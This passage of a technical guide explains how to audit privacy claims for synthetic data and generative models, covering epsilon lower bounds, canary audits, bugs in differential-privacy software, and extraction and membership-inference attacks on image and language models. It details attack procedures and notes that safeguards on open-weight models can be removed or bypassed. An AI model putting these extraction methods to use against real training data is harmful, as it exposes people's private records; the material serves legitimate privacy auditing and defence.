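The limits in the previous section are proved for an algorithm, and the hospital's software may not implement that algorithm correctly. A programmer who adds too little noise, or who reads the list of countries from the raw data, breaks the guarantee without leaving a visible sign in the table. In a privacy audit, the auditor looks for such faults by attacking the software many times. The auditor then uses how often the attacks succeed to calculate a lower bound on the real ε, and compares that bound with the claimed ε.

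### From error rates to epsilon

Suppose the hospital's software claims an ε of 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditor picks one record, trains 1,000 generators on data with that record and 1,000 on the same data without it, and attacks the table each generator produces. The attack outputs "member" for 30 of the tables made with the record and 1 of those made without it.

Differential privacy requires that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Solving for ε gives

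ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The matching limit on "non-member" answers gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and the auditor uses the larger of the two bounds.

With a TPR of 3% and an FPR of 0.1%, the lower bound on ε is ln(30), or about 3.4, well above the claimed ε. But this bound depends on a single false positive, so the auditor replaces each rate with a 95% confidence limit. The TPR is probably at least 2.2% and the FPR at most 0.47%, which gives ε ≥ 1.5. This bound doesn't exceed the claimed ε, so the audit hasn't shown a fault. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

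The same counts go further if the software states its guarantee as μ, the number that describes the whole trade-off between the two error rates. For Gaussian noise, the claimed ε of 2 corresponds to a μ of 0.50. The bound is

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

and with the same confidence limits it comes to −2.02 + 2.59 = 0.57. That is above 0.50, so the 2,000 runs that left the ε claim standing refute the μ claim. A vendor who publishes μ makes its software easier to check.

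### How many runs it takes

Suppose the software copies its list of countries from the training data, and "Bhutan" appears in 90% of the tables made with the patient's record and in none of the others. The real ε is infinite, because one outcome is common with the patient and impossible without. The bound the auditor can prove depends on the number of runs:

| Runs with and without the patient | Tables containing "Bhutan" | Lower bound on ε |
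|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 9 and 0 | 0.85 |
| 100 + 100 | 90 and 0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 + 1,000 | 900 and 0 | 5.7 |

Ten runs each way are enough to refute a claimed ε of 0.5, but even a perfect attack over 1,000 runs each way can't prove an ε above 5.8. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, call this ceiling the maximum auditable ε. They report that earlier researchers needed a million runs to audit a claimed ε of 10 with the first formula, while a later audit based on μ needed about 1,000.

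At ten minutes a run, 2,000 runs take about two weeks on one machine. An audit of the software can be much quicker. Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, so the auditor can test the software on a tiny invented one. This also keeps the patients' records out of the test.

### Faults in real software

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro audited two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a neural generator. They trained 10,000 models for each experiment, using 6,000 to train the attack if it needed training, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to test it.

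Four of the six implementations leaked far more than they claimed, even when the attacker saw only the synthetic table and the data were 1,000 ordinary records. All four read the list of categories, or the lowest and highest values, directly from the input. An attack using counting queries detected an excessive leak in 16 of 24 experiments. An attack based on the distance to the closest record detected it in 7. In the 9 it missed, its AUC was about 0.5, while the counting-query attack's AUC was at least 0.95.

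To look for other faults, Annamalai and colleagues built small datasets in which the columns take the same values with and without the target. They found that one DPWGAN library reused the same random seed, which makes the noise predictable. They found another fault in a version of DPWGAN that its developers had submitted to a NIST competition, where experts had reviewed it for privacy. For small values of ε, this version used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training, so one extra patient changed the number of training steps. With a claimed ε of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the audit measured an ε of 35.8.

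An older version of the PrivBayes library DataSynthesizer added too little noise. An audit measured an ε of 2.03 when the claimed value was 1, and 3.92 when it was 2. The audit missed the fault at a claimed ε of 10 because the real value was above the maximum auditable ε.

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six public versions of the generator PATE-GAN in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*. PATE-GAN divides the patients into separate groups and trains one "teacher" network on each. The teachers vote on whether an artificial record looks real, and the software adds noise to the count. The guarantee depends on each patient belonging to only one group, so that one patient can change only one vote.

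All six versions leaked more than their claimed ε of 1 when attacked through the synthetic data alone, both on an invented dataset and on a real one about cervical cancer. Ganev and colleagues then read the code and found 19 privacy violations and 5 other bugs. Two versions had no teachers, only one network that saw every patient. In another, an indexing error gave every teacher the same group of patients. Four took value ranges from the raw data.

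The count of 19 overstates the danger a little, since two of the errors made the software overestimate the ε it had used. But the two versions with those errors were the closest to the published algorithm, and they still leaked heavily. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be PATE-GAN's privacy analysis, which differs from that of the method it builds on, so correcting the code might not be enough.

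Some of the bugs were errors in calculating *sensitivity*, the most that one person's data can change a result. Sensitivity determines how much noise the software needs. One PATE-GAN version used a Python bitwise operator instead of the power operator, and another multiplied where it should have divided. Both mistakes made the calculated sensitivity too small, so the software added too little noise.

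Floating-point errors are harder to find. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the values it can produce from 200 plus noise differ slightly from those it can produce from 201 plus noise. An output that only one of the two counts could have produced reveals whether the patient was included, however large the noise. Researchers have found such weaknesses in MST and AIM. They probably matter most to a data holder who publishes the noisy counts or the fitted model, because the rows of a synthetic table don't show the last digits of the noisy counts.

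Developers were slow to fix the faults that these audits found. Annamalai and colleagues reported their findings in February 2024. By May, one vendor had added a warning for users, but the Synthcity library still contained both of its faults. Ganev and colleagues contacted the developers of all six PATE-GAN versions in June 2024, and nobody had fixed any of the bugs by February 2025.

### How close an audit can get

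An audit is *tight* if its lower bound is close to the real ε. A loose audit can only catch large faults, such as a leaked country list, and would miss software that adds half the noise it should.

Tight audits of table generators have needed a much stronger attacker than the one the hospital fears. Annamalai and colleagues audited MST at an ε of 4 on a dataset built to maximise the leak. They measured an ε of 0.00 when the attacker saw only the synthetic table and 3.10 when the attacker also saw the fitted model. Someone who ran only the first attack could easily have concluded that MST leaks nothing.

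In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) came closer to the theoretical value. They trained 5,000 models on ten identical records of zeros and another 5,000 on the same data plus one record of ones, so the target stood out in every count. The attacker saw both the synthetic rows and the generator's internal noisy counts. The software's settings implied a μ of 0.45, and the audit measured 0.43. With 4,000 models in the final test, such an estimate varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the result is consistent with the theory. Earlier audits at the same nominal ε of 1 had reported zero, partly because their method of choosing thresholds was unstable.

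The match is impressive but covers less than the title suggests. In the main experiment, MST and AIM counted only single columns, so the audit tested the noise but not the choice of which column combinations to count. The 0.43 is also a Bayesian bound, which lacks the usual guarantee on how often it would be wrong. The nominal ε of 1 assumes a lenient δ of 0.01. At a δ of 10⁻⁵, the same noise corresponds to an ε of about 1.8.

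Ganev and colleagues, who reanalysed AIM with μ in their work on end-to-end accounting, later closed the largest gap in the auditing by letting the generator choose its own columns. Again using 10,000 models, they measured a μ of 0.50 against a theoretical 0.53. Their audit still left out the private choice of bins and categories, the step where four of the six implementations had failed in 2024.

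### One training run

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a generation method that doesn't train on the private data, concludes that tight audits need too many runs for use in production. Counts from a single generator are not a safe substitute, although the formula can give the same ε for them. The hospital's earlier membership test flagged 30 of 1,000 members and 1 of 1,000 non-members, the same counts as in the audit of 2,000 generators, so the formula would again give an ε of at least 1.5.

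That calculation isn't valid, because the confidence limits assume 2,000 separate trials and the hospital ran only one. Anything unusual in that training run may have shifted many patients' scores together. The guarantee for one patient also weakens to 1,000ε when 1,000 patients join the data at once.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to make the idea work. The auditor flips a separate coin for each of many records to decide whether it goes into the training data, trains once, and then guesses the coin flips, abstaining where the evidence is weak. Researchers often use *canaries* for this, artificial records planted in the data because their traces are easy to find. With pure differential privacy, the number of correct guesses out of *r* can't tend to be higher than the number of heads from *r* tosses of a coin that lands heads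 with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The coin lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for an ε of 1. Suppose the hospital had included each patient at random with even odds, and had planned in advance to guess that the 31 patients with the highest scores were included. If 30 of the 31 guesses are correct, then with 95% confidence the coin's probability of heads is at least 86%, so ε is at least 1.78. This bound is higher than the one from 2,000 runs because it needs only one confidence limit.

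Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with a claimed ε of 4 and measured 1.8. Planting the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

### What a single run can miss

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that the shortfall isn't only a matter of weak attacks. They describe three procedures with an infinite ε on which even the best one-run auditor does little or no better than guessing:

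- A procedure publishes the full record of one randomly chosen patient. The auditor has to guess about many patients and has learned about only one.
- A procedure publishes the whole dataset once in a thousand runs and nothing otherwise. A single run will almost certainly miss it.
- A procedure publishes only whether the number of patients with epilepsy is odd or even. Someone who knows everyone else's diagnosis can work out the last one, but the auditor has randomised all of them and can't.

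The last problem, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, is the most serious in noisy gradient training, where every update mixes many people's contributions. The first problem resembles the hospital's worry. If the generator exposes only the patient from Bhutan, a one-run audit has only one informative guess to count.

Better statistics have recovered part of the shortfall. Most one-run methods reduce each canary's score to a guess of "in" or "out". Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores, fit one bell curve to the canaries in the training data and another to those left out, and calculate ε from how far apart the curves are. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 8, they measured about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 from two earlier methods. Their auditor has to observe every noisy step of training, and the bound holds only if the scores follow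 bell curves.

The hospital can't apply that method to AIM, which has no canary gradients to follow. Annamalai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they didn't see how to adapt one-run methods to generators. Adding a thousand invented patients as canaries to the hospital's 10,000 real ones would also distort the statistics, so the hospital would have to discard the audited generator and train a new one.

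### Auditing the table without canaries

Amin and colleagues' framework for distinguishing real leaks from phantom ones avoids these difficulties. It needs one training run, the synthetic data and a holdout set, but no canaries.

The hospital could list every pair of country and diagnosis that belongs to exactly one of its 20,000 patients, then check which of those pairs appear together in a synthetic row. If coin flips decided who went into the training half and the generator learned nothing about individuals, about half of the matches should belong to training patients. With an ε-differentially private generator, the expected share is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), as in the one-run audit. If *A* is a lower confidence limit on the share, then

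ε ≥ ln(*A* / (1 − *A*))

Suppose 60 rare pairs appear, 48 from the training half and 12 from the holdout half. The training share is 80%, with a lower limit of about 64%, so ε is at least 0.58. The hospital has good evidence of a leak and a list of 48 patients to review, though it can't tell which of those matches are accidental.

The limit becomes looser when several matches come from the same person. Amin and colleagues had a language model rewrite a set of newspaper comments and found 1,368 rare phrases in the output, of which 1,358 came from the training half. The lower limit on the share was only 31%, so the test found no leak, presumably because a few people accounted for most of the overlapping phrases. A second test, which counts people instead of phrases and compares meaning instead of wording, gave a lower limit of 5.3 on ε for the same output.

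Some of their figures need care. For one fine-tuned model, they report a lower limit of 0.83 on a share of 0.58, which is impossible. The counts of leaked personal details from the same model don't have this problem.

When the model was trained with differential privacy at an ε of 10, the estimated ε was zero in every test. That is consistent with the guarantee, but the real ε could also have been 3, with too few matches to reveal it. The framework can't settle the case of the patient from Bhutan either, because a single match gives a lower bound of zero on ε.

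### Reading the result

A lower bound above the claimed ε shows a fault at the stated confidence level. Before blaming the software, the auditor should check that the test matches the claim. If the guarantee covers removing one patient but the audit swaps one patient for another, a correct generator can show up to twice the claimed ε. A program whose true ε equals the claimed value will also sometimes fail by chance, so the auditor should repeat a narrowly failed audit with fresh runs.

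A bound well below the claim is inconclusive by itself, because the attack may be weak, the runs too few or the chosen record too ordinary. The auditor can test the audit's sensitivity by halving the noise and running the audit again. If the bound hardly moves, the audit couldn't have detected that fault in the original software either.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) defines a good audit as one that needs only one or two runs, uses only the final output of unmodified software, and gives a bound that matches the real ε. None of the audits described here has all three properties, so the hospital has to choose among them. To check its software, it should run a tight audit on a small invented dataset and repeat it with each new version. Training 10,000 models on a reduced Adult dataset took Annamalai and colleagues between 35 minutes and about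 14 hours on a 32-core server, depending on the generator. To learn about the risk to its patients, the hospital should attack generators trained on its own data and include the step that builds the list of categories in the audit.

A measured ε for a generator without differential privacy is only the best result of the attacks tried. For one set of rewritten financial texts, the person-level test of Amin and colleagues gave lower bounds on ε of 0 when it searched for personal details, 0.25 when it compared meanings and 2.04 when it searched for copied phrases. A vendor who had run only the first version could have advertised an "empirical epsilon of 0". If the hospital reports such a figure, it should call it a lower bound and state the attack, the number of runs or guesses, and the confidence level.

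## Image and text generators: what changes

The hospital also holds chest X-rays and discharge letters. It could train an image generator on the X-rays and *fine-tune* a language model on the letters, which means training an existing model further on the hospital's own text. The three kinds of measure still apply, but a picture or a passage has no columns, so the hospital can't count the values that two records share. Outsiders also usually get the model, through an interface or as a file of weights, instead of a single table.

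### When a picture counts as a copy

The simplest comparison goes pixel by pixel. If pictures *a* and *b* have *d* values each, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their distance is

ℓ₂(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *d* )

Shifting a picture slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel value, so a copy can look like a new picture when images are compared pixel by pixel. The opposite error is also possible, because real chest X-rays of two different people in the same position are already close to each other, so a new X-ray can look like a copy.

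Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, reduce the second error by comparing each distance with its surroundings. For a generated picture *g* and a training picture *x*, they compute

score = ℓ₂(*g*, *x*) / (0.5 × average distance from *g* to its 50 nearest training pictures)

A score below 0.9 marks a possible copy, which someone then checks by eye. If the nearest X-ray is at 0.05 and the 50 nearest average 0.20, the score is 0.5 and the picture is a possible copy. If the 50 nearest average 0.06, the score is 1.7 and the closeness means little. The rule can miss copies of repeated pictures. If the training set contains 50 copies of one photograph, a perfect imitation is equally close to all of them and scores about 2. Models tend to memorise repeated pictures most, so the tester should remove duplicates before searching.

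The alternative is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a picture so that similar pictures get similar lists. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) uses a network built for detecting copies and counts a similarity of 0.75 or more as memorisation. Such a network can recognise a cropped or recoloured copy, but it can also overlook a small detail that matters, such as a patient's name printed in the corner of an X-ray that otherwise resembles no patient's. The 0.75 threshold is a convention, so the hospital should check how often its generated X-rays reach it when compared with those of patients in the holdout set.

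### When a passage counts as a copy

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. Some testers also accept approximate matches, where editing no more than 10% of the continuation would reproduce the original.

Common wording can make a leak look larger than it is. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on financial texts with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 10, and searched its output for sequences of 11 to 20 words that occurred in only one source record. They found 13,693, but 6,424 of these came from holdout records, which the model had never seen. A model trained on discharge letters would similarly produce many long, polite sentences that happen to match one patient's letter.

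Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Amin and colleagues audited rewritten newspaper comments, including one about football clubs owned by drug traffickers that made the same argument as the original in different words. A membership attack based on shared phrases had an AUC of 0.73 on these comments, while one based on text embeddings reached 0.93.

Embeddings aren't always better: in the audit of rewritten financial texts, copied phrases revealed more. Embeddings can also pair texts that share a subject but few facts. Amin and colleagues present one such pair as a leak. The closest match in the output to Richard Hunt, an invented childcare worker, is a childcare worker with the same name but a different birth date and different parents. The name and job did carry over, but anyone relying on the other details would be misinformed. The hospital needs to search for both copied phrases and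 close embeddings, with the same checks as for the rows of a table.

### How much image models reproduce

An *extraction* attack tries to make a model reproduce items from its training data. In the best-known test of image models, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion in 2023 using the captions of images that appeared many times in its training data. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), they recovered 94 images under a strict pixel-distance test and 109 by eye. The attack generated 175 million images, according to Kowalczuk and colleagues.

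Newer attacks need far fewer attempts:

| Model | Pictures generated | Distinct training images recovered | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (2023 study) | 175 million | 94 | Captions of repeated images |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2023 method rerun | 250,000 | 5 to 7 | Sampling and filtering |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, MGE | 250,000 | 27 | The model's internals |
| Diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, MGE | 131,072 | 141 | The model's internals |
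| VAR-d30 (autoregressive) | 5,000 | 698 | Part of each training image |

Mei and colleagues' attack, MGE, steers the model while it is generating. At some of the steps, a membership test estimates how likely the emerging picture is to come from the training data, and the attack adjusts the picture to raise that estimate. At first this mostly produced pictures that passed the test without matching any training image. Averaging the test's signal over randomly shifted, resized and recoloured versions of the picture fixed this, and raised the number of images recovered from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 18 to 141. The run took about three hours on one graphics card. On a set of portrait photographs, the closest case to personal data, the attack recovered 23 images, compared with 2 to 4 for the older method.

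Extraction rates depend on what the tester counts. In one setting that Mei and colleagues tried, the model produced 13,885 duplicates, more than a tenth of its output, but only 18 distinct training images, an extraction rate of 0.014%. A hospital needs the number of distinct images to know how many patients are exposed, and the share of outputs that are copies to know how often an ordinary user would see a real X-ray.

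The 698 images in the last row need a different interpretation again, because the attacker already had them. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested VAR-d30, an *autoregressive* image model, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. They searched its training images for the 5,000 that it predicted best, gave it the beginning of each, and checked whether it completed the picture. The result is strong evidence of memorisation but a poor estimate of what a stranger could obtain.

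Membership inference also worked on the same model. At an FPR of 1%, the attack identified 94.57% of its training images, compared with 3.05% for the smallest model in the same family and at most 6.38% for any diffusion model. Because the attacks on autoregressive and diffusion models differed, Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran the same simple attack on both, and it beat guessing only on the autoregressive models. These results favour a diffusion model for the X-rays, or at least a smaller autoregressive one.

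These figures do not describe the newest image services. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026), which tests ways of preventing copies, reports that benchmarks still centre on older versions of Stable Diffusion. To study the later SDXL, the paper had to induce copying by fine-tuning the model on 51 known pairs of prompts and images.

### How much language models reproduce

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models through their public interfaces in August and September 2025. They measured the share of a book that a model reproduced nearly word for word, counting only long continuous stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best run on each model gave:

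| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models. Newer models have since replaced all four, but refusals can still affect such measurements. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% reflects its safeguards as well as its memory. Someone who has a model's weights can often remove or bypass such safeguards.

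A bestseller is also a poor stand-in for a discharge letter when measuring extraction. Copies and quotations of a bestseller appear all over the web, while most letters appear once. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, notes that extraction is associated with duplication in studies of image models. The hospital therefore has to measure extraction on its own letters, after removing duplicates from the training set.

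### Membership inference on language models

To score a membership attack, the tester needs texts that were in the training data and comparable texts that weren't. For a commercial model, outsiders rarely know which texts were included. Many studies therefore used texts from before the model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members, and reported AUCs of around 0.8. But later texts mention different events, products and people, so a program could score well by guessing the date of each text, without using the model.

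The sound approach is to train shadow models on randomly chosen texts, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did it anyway. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. The attack works like this:

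1. Take a pool of texts twice as large as the training set.
2. Train 128 shadow models, each on a random half of the pool, so that every text is in about half of them.
3. For each text, record the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, in the models that trained on it and in those that didn't.
4. Compare the target model's loss on that text with the two groups, and call the text a member if it fits the first group better.

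When Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one pass over a dataset of the size usually recommended for it, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 hardly helped. The researchers see this as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting.

The ceiling rises quickly when the model sees each text more than once. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after training once on the full dataset, and 0.744 after training twice on half the data. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Larger models were also more exposed when trained on the same amount of data. Both findings suggest a higher risk for the hospital, which would probably fine-tune a large model with several passes over a small set of letters. Longer texts and texts that the model saw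 late in training were also easier to identify.

Hayes and colleagues then checked whether membership attacks find the texts that a model will recite. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest attack scores, 713 were members. Yet the most extractable of these had a chance of only about 1 in 100,000 of coming out in a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

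1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to reach 90%. For these models, being identifiable as a member was not a sign of being easy to extract.

Mei and colleagues found that their attack on image models recovered more images when a more accurate membership test steered it (33, 70 and 141 for three tests of increasing accuracy). This is compatible with the results of Hayes and colleagues, who only prompted the model and didn't use a membership signal to guide generation. The image models had probably also seen each picture many times. Still, the hospital can't substitute a membership test for an extraction test, or the reverse.

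### Planted secrets

Since letters contain few details that are easy to search for, the hospital can plant some. It invents a sentence such as "The patient's locker code is 483920", with random digits, and adds it to a letter before fine-tuning. Afterwards it asks how likely the model finds that code compared with all the other six-digit codes. *Exposure*, a measure that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns the rank into a number of bits:

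exposure = log₂(number of possible codes / rank of the planted code)

If the planted code ranks first out of a million, its exposure is about 20 bits, which means the model has memorised it. If it ranks in the middle, its exposure is 1 bit. A model that learned nothing would reach 10 bits only about once in 1,000 tries, because the code would have to rank in the top thousandth by luck.

Exposure can also test a differential privacy guarantee. With a pure epsilon of 2, planting a code in one letter can multiply its chance of reaching 10 bits of exposure by at most e², or 7.4, so the chance stays below 0.8%. If the hospital plants the same code in ten letters and the guarantee covers single letters, the factor becomes e²⁰, and reaching 10 bits can't refute the guarantee.

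The hospital can also plant codes once, four times and sixteen times to learn how much repetition the model needs before it memorises a detail. It should write the surrounding sentences in the style of its real letters, and fine-tune the release version without the codes.

*Responsible Diffusion* warns that exposure measured from a single training run may underestimate leakage in diffusion models that leak less. Averaging over several runs would help. Low exposure also doesn't show that other kinds of information are safe, since a model that hasn't memorized a string of digits may still have memorized an unusual family story.

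### When only the text is released

The hospital could keep the fine-tuned model and publish only 10,000 artificial letters. It could still plant canaries, but an auditor would have to find their traces in the letters. In one method, which Amin and colleagues use as a benchmark, the auditor makes 1,000 canaries, each consisting of the first 20 tokens of a real record followed by 30 generated tokens. The auditor puts half of the canaries in the training data, builds a simple model of word sequences from the published text, and checks which canaries are more likely under that model, correcting the scores with four reference models.

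On the rewritten texts, this method had AUCs of between 0.51 and 0.53. Amin and colleagues' own search for rare phrases and close meanings did much better on most of the datasets. One likely reason is that rewriting destroys an odd canary more thoroughly than a real person's story. But on one fine-tuned model, trained on invented biographies, the canaries gave an AUC of 0.56 while the search did no better than guessing. The hospital could reasonably start with the search, which takes less work, and add canaries if it finds nothing.

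A model's output still needs an audit even if the model was told to leave out personal details. Amin and colleagues instructed a model to rewrite job postings without personal details, then found 121 in the output that each belonged to only one source record. Of these, 116 came from the training half of the records.

### What epsilon protects in a language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), states an ε of at most 2 at a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At an FPR of 1%, no attack on a single protected unit can therefore exceed a TPR of 7.4%. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so this limit does not cover a person whose text spans several sequences.

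Google made the sequences by packing short documents together and splitting long ones. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats every copy as a separate unit, so a private fact in a document that appears seven times could have a total epsilon of up to 14. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), a blog post on the same model, explains that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. It adds that protecting whole users would be better where the data clearly belong to users.

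Hospital letters belong to patients. As with repeated rows in a table, the hospital should cap the number of letters per patient, and the training software should limit the combined influence of each patient's letters.

Ownership of a text can also be unclear. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) fine-tunes one model on Enron emails with a privacy guarantee for each user, and another on web pages about mathematics with a guarantee for each example. The paper excludes received emails, forwarded messages and duplicated threads, because records with several authors need a more complicated guarantee. A discharge letter that describes a mother's illness in her daughter's family history raises the same difficulty, because a cap per patient would protect only the daughter.

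The VaultGemma report criticises the common practice of applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, since the base model may already have memorised personal information from the web. This matters less for the hospital, whose duty is to the people in its letters. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented tools for fine-tuning Google's Gemma models on private data, along with extraction tests run before and after tuning. For text, Ponomareva and colleagues consider private fine-tuning the best way to produce good synthetic data when the owner has enough data and computing power.

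Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and comparing its output with the next 50. It found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some. This is consistent with VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee, but a search for matching words would miss a paraphrased fact. The guarantee covers paraphrases too, provided the fact appears in only one training sequence.

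### What the noise costs

The first three rows below come from the VaultGemma report and show the percentage of correct answers on standard tests. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, no privacy) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, 2019) |
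|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to models from about five years earlier that were trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma has an advantage over GPT-2 on the AI articles, because GPT-2 finished training before most of their subjects existed. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though it had probably trained on them and GPT-2 hadn't.

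Fine-tuning costs less, but the model may also learn less from it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on new Wikipedia articles, and their privacy guarantee covered each 512-token sequence. For the articles on AI, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning. Afterwards, 37.7% were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8, so at an epsilon of 8 the model had learned nothing measurable from these articles. Human checkers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text. On the science articles, though, both private models did slightly better than the original.

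In a smaller experiment, invented facts appeared up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the training data. The model learned none of them when trained with an epsilon of 13 or 6. A guarantee for one example allows a lot of leakage about a fact that appears 60 times, so the noise protected these facts far more than the guarantee required.

The danger with discharge letters is that the model fills gaps with invented details, such as a plausible but wrong dose. The hospital wouldn't notice these errors from *perplexity*, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. In these experiments, the private models often had better perplexity but got more facts wrong.

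### Behind an interface or with open weights

| Question | Model behind an interface | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone get a patient's text or X-ray out? | Extraction rate within the query limit, with the output filter on and off | Extraction rate with no filter or query limit, including attacks that use the internals |
| Can someone tell that a patient's record was in the training data? | Attacks on the outputs, plus the loss if the service returns probabilities | Attacks on the loss, with shadow models |
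| Does the model memorise rare details? | Exposure of planted codes, measured by the hospital | The same |
| What is the most that any attack could learn about one patient? | Differential privacy with the patient as the unit | The same |

The hospital has the model's weights even if outsiders don't, so it can measure the loss and the exposure of planted codes before opening an interface. The results will overstate what a user who sees only text can do, but that is safer than understating it. They will also remain valid if the service later starts returning probabilities.

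Testing with the filter off is important because the filter is separate software that can fail. Filters also usually match words, so they may miss a paraphrased diagnosis. If extraction succeeds with the filter off and fails with it on, the patients' privacy depends on the filter, and the hospital should never publish those weights.

Query limits also need to account for the total across users. If a letter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing per attempt, one user with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but at least one of a thousand such users would almost certainly see it. If the hospital offers the model only through an interface, it can notice the pattern in its logs and withdraw the model. It can't do this after publishing the weights, and attacks will keep improving, so models with open weights have the strongest case for a patient-level privacy guarantee.

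## Choosing the measures: four worked cases

The right measure depends on what an organisation releases, who might attack it and what harm it fears. The three families differ as follows:

| | Distance scores | Simulated attacks | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the result | How close the synthetic rows lie to training records | An attacker can learn at least this much | An attacker can learn at most this much about one person |
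| Holdout data | Yes, ideally as large as the training set | Usually | No |
| Extra training runs | None | From none to over 1,000 per target | None |
| Control of training | No | Only for planting records | Yes |
| Main cost | Seconds of computing | Minutes to weeks of computing | Less accurate data |
| Suits | Early checks on a table | Any release, above all one without a guarantee | Repeated releases, public files, open weights |
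| How it misleads | A table passes but exposes a few people | A weak attack fails and the generator looks safe | Epsilon is large, covers a row instead of a person, or comes from faulty software |

Published guides put these measures in different orders. *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis*, a guide from the Singapore government, starts with quick "smoke tests" such as distance scores, moves on to simulated attacks, and adds differential privacy where the data holder needs a formal guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues start with differential privacy and use attacks to check it. Pilgram and colleagues' expert panel recommends membership and attribute attacks with or without differential privacy, unless epsilon is close to 0.

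The holdout set that the Singapore guide requires is a safer baseline than attacks on the real data, which the guide also recommends as a comparison. The guide suggests that equal attack success on the synthetic and real data may reflect the dataset and not a leak. That inference is risky because a synthetic table that copied every training record would produce the same result.

Haney and colleagues propose that a privacy measure should describe a definite attack, be hard to game, work for particular groups as well as for the average, become less uncertain with more computing, convert to the same unit as a formal guarantee, and finish in reasonable time. Repeatedly training a generator with and without one person's record meets all the criteria except the last, and the four cases below differ mainly in how they deal with the computing time.

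### The hospital's single public table

The hospital cannot withdraw its table once it is released, and it fears that readers will learn patients' diagnoses. It therefore uses attribute inference as its main measure, with the holdout patients as the baseline. The simulated attacker knows the hospital's four quasi-identifiers and tries every combination of them.

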